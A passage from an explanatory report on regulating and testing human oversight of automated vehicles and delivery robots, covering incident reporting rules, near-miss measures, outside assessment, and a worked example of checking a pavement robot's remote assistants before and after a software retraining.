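| Operator load | Too many machines or requests per person | The proposed US Part 108 would record flight times and staff, but not waiting times |

The 2024 text of Regulation 171 (on EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to report at least once a year and to give counts relative to hours or distance. If a manufacturer changes the system significantly during the year, the report must distinguish between the versions. An authority could then see whether drivers ignored warnings more often after an update. It can also agree with the manufacturer on additional information, so it could get figures on late takeovers and overrides without waiting for an amendment.

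In the United States, NHTSA (2026) is seeking a three-year renewal of its incident reporting for driver assistance and automated driving, with lighter requirements focused on safety-critical information. Crash reports can help investigators find out what a person did, but an unanswered request that did not lead to a crash would probably not appear in them. Exoskeletons have a similar gap. The FDA's device reports concern injuries and malfunctions, so they would not show a companion's slow response if it caused no harm.

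Near misses are the most valuable of the five because they are more common than crashes, but a computer has to recognise them. GlobalAutoRegs describes research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using recordings from a US driving study with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to select recordings for a person to review, but in an automatic count false alarms would outnumber real near misses.

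Proposals have differed on whether manufacturers must report lapses by remote staff. One, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete from the guidance's list of reportable failures any departure from the remote intervention described in the safety case, on the grounds that such departures do not breach any of the regulation's performance requirements. A proposal for the July 2026 session, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would list these departures, along with breaches of the requirements on how the system interacts with its user.

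The argument for deletion is logically consistent, but deletion leaves two gaps in the regulation instead of one. Because the regulation sets no requirements for remote assistants, an authority might never learn that a company's assistants were failing to do what the company promised in its safety case. As a partial remedy, a British paper from October suggests developing requirements for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support does not arrive.

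### Who should assess

A company's own engineers know best how its machine fails, but they already know what its warnings mean, so they may not notice when one is unclear. This is a reason to test people other than engineers, and also to involve an outside assessor, who should at least choose some of the scenarios and watch some of the sessions.

The draft UN guidance allows this but does not require it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE proposed wording that would let an assessor decide that more scenarios are necessary and ask the manufacturer for the evidence "under agreed upon protocols". Another proposal names ISO/IEC 17025, a standard on the competence and impartiality of laboratories, as relevant to testing, but would not require the manufacturer or an outside laboratory to be accredited under it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities may therefore differ in how much independence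 they expect. They can compare their methods at a UN workshop on putting the regulations into practice, which first met in October 2026.

Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. Waymo and Tesla keep their cars' request rates secret, and trade associations for carmakers and suppliers proposed changes to the UN provisions on confidentiality in December 2025. Confidentiality can also cause problems between companies. Britain has considered letting suppliers get approval for an automated driving system separately from the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists independent audits and fewer repeated assessments among the benefits, but warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If a supplier withheld information, a carmaker might design the takeover warning without knowing how often the supplier's software will trigger it.

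A company can more easily justify keeping its raw records from competitors than from the assessor. As a workable compromise, it could give the assessor those records in confidence and let the assessor choose which recordings to examine. The public could still see the definitions, the number of trials and the result.

Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. If each participant costs $300 in fees and staff time, a test with 15 people costs $4,500 and one with 299 costs about $90,000. The larger test adds about $9 per robot for a company with 10,000 robots, but nearly $4,500 per robot for a company with 20. A fleet of 20 also takes five times as long as a fleet of 100 to collect the same evidence in service. Small companies could share test scenes and laboratories, or start in places where a failure would do little harm. Accepting weaker evidence for the same risk would be harder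 to defend, because the danger to pedestrians doesn't depend on the company's size.

### One pavement robot, before and after retraining

The delivery company in the written example above has 100 robots and ten remote assistants. Assistants must answer within 60 seconds even if 20 robots send requests at the same time, and no more than one in 10,000 permissions to cross may be wrong. These figures and the others below are assumptions.

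The audit finds a fault before anyone runs a test. Assistants are required to have no other task, but two of the ten on the rota also answer telephone calls from the public. If answering each robot takes 30 seconds, the remaining eight assistants can deal with 16 robots in the time allowed, and four robots will wait too long. The company gives the calls to somebody else.

In the first user test, 15 newly trained assistants, none of them engineers, judge recorded crossings. Three let the robot cross on a red signal. In the interviews, they explain that they were looking at the signal for the road alongside, which was more prominent in the picture. The company changes the camera view and repeats that part of the test.

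Next the company tries to measure the error rate. If 5 per cent of requests come when crossing is unsafe, and assistants approve all the safe ones, the limit allows them to approve no more than 0.19 per cent of the unsafe ones. To show that they meet this limit, assistants would have to judge about 1,600 unsafe scenes without an error. But assistants who see danger in every scene will be readier to refuse than on an ordinary shift, so the result would be too favourable. If only 5 per cent of the scenes were unsafe, as on the road, the test would need more than 31,000 scenes. The company settles for the shorter test as a check for gross errors and leaves the rest to monitoring.

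It also sends 20 requests at once to the full team. Each batch of 20 counts as one trial, because a problem that delays one answer may delay them all. After 59 successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5 per cent. Separately, staff leave 299 requests unanswered to check that the robot keeps to the side and leaves room for a wheelchair.

For the first few weeks on the street, an attendant walks near each robot. This trial shows that low sun hides the signal on one road every afternoon, a problem the recorded scenes had not included.

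In service, each robot works ten hours a day and makes 0.84 requests an hour, so the fleet makes 840 requests a day and gets about 800 permissions. At that rate, the company would need 38 days without a wrong permission to show that it meets its limit. One error would extend this to about 60 days. Crash reports would miss most errors because the robot still avoids collisions by itself. A second person therefore has to review the recordings without knowing the first person's answer. At 30 seconds per recording, the review takes nearly seven hours a day.

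After six months, the company retrains the software on its recordings, and the new version asks for help only a quarter as often. To check whether the software has become more capable or merely more confident, the company replays 3,000 scenes that it kept out of the training data, in all of which assistants refused permission to cross. The new version crosses without asking in six of them, or 0.2 per cent. The fleet meets about 42 such situations a day, so the robots would make one dangerous crossing roughly every 12 days. The assistants' permitted error rate allows about the same number, so the update could double the total even though the robots ask for help less often. The company corrects the software and repeats the test with fresh scenes.

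The update also reveals a flaw in the requirement. If the new version handles the easy crossings itself, the 42 dangerous requests a day make up 20 per cent of the total instead of 5 per cent. Assistants who are as good as before would then give nearly five wrong permissions in every 10,000, even though the daily number had not changed. The company should therefore count wrong permissions per crossing made by the fleet. Otherwise it would break the rule by improving its robots, and could comply by having them ask more easy questions.

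The company still needs ten assistants because 20 robots could still ask for help at once. Each assistant now answers 21 requests a day instead of 84, so they get less practice, and the mix of requests is harder. The company therefore repeats the user test with experienced assistants, using scenes from the new version, and asks them what they think the robot can now do by itself. It also repeats the rehearsals with 20 requests. It doesn't need to repeat the tests of unanswered requests if the retraining didn't change the part of the software that handles them.

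Ten robots get the update first. Together they make only about 21 requests a day, which is enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small change in the error rate. Once the whole fleet has the new version, the company needs another 38 days without a wrong permission to show that its assistants are no more dangerous than before. If it retrains the software every month, it will never complete the 38 days for one version before the next arrives.
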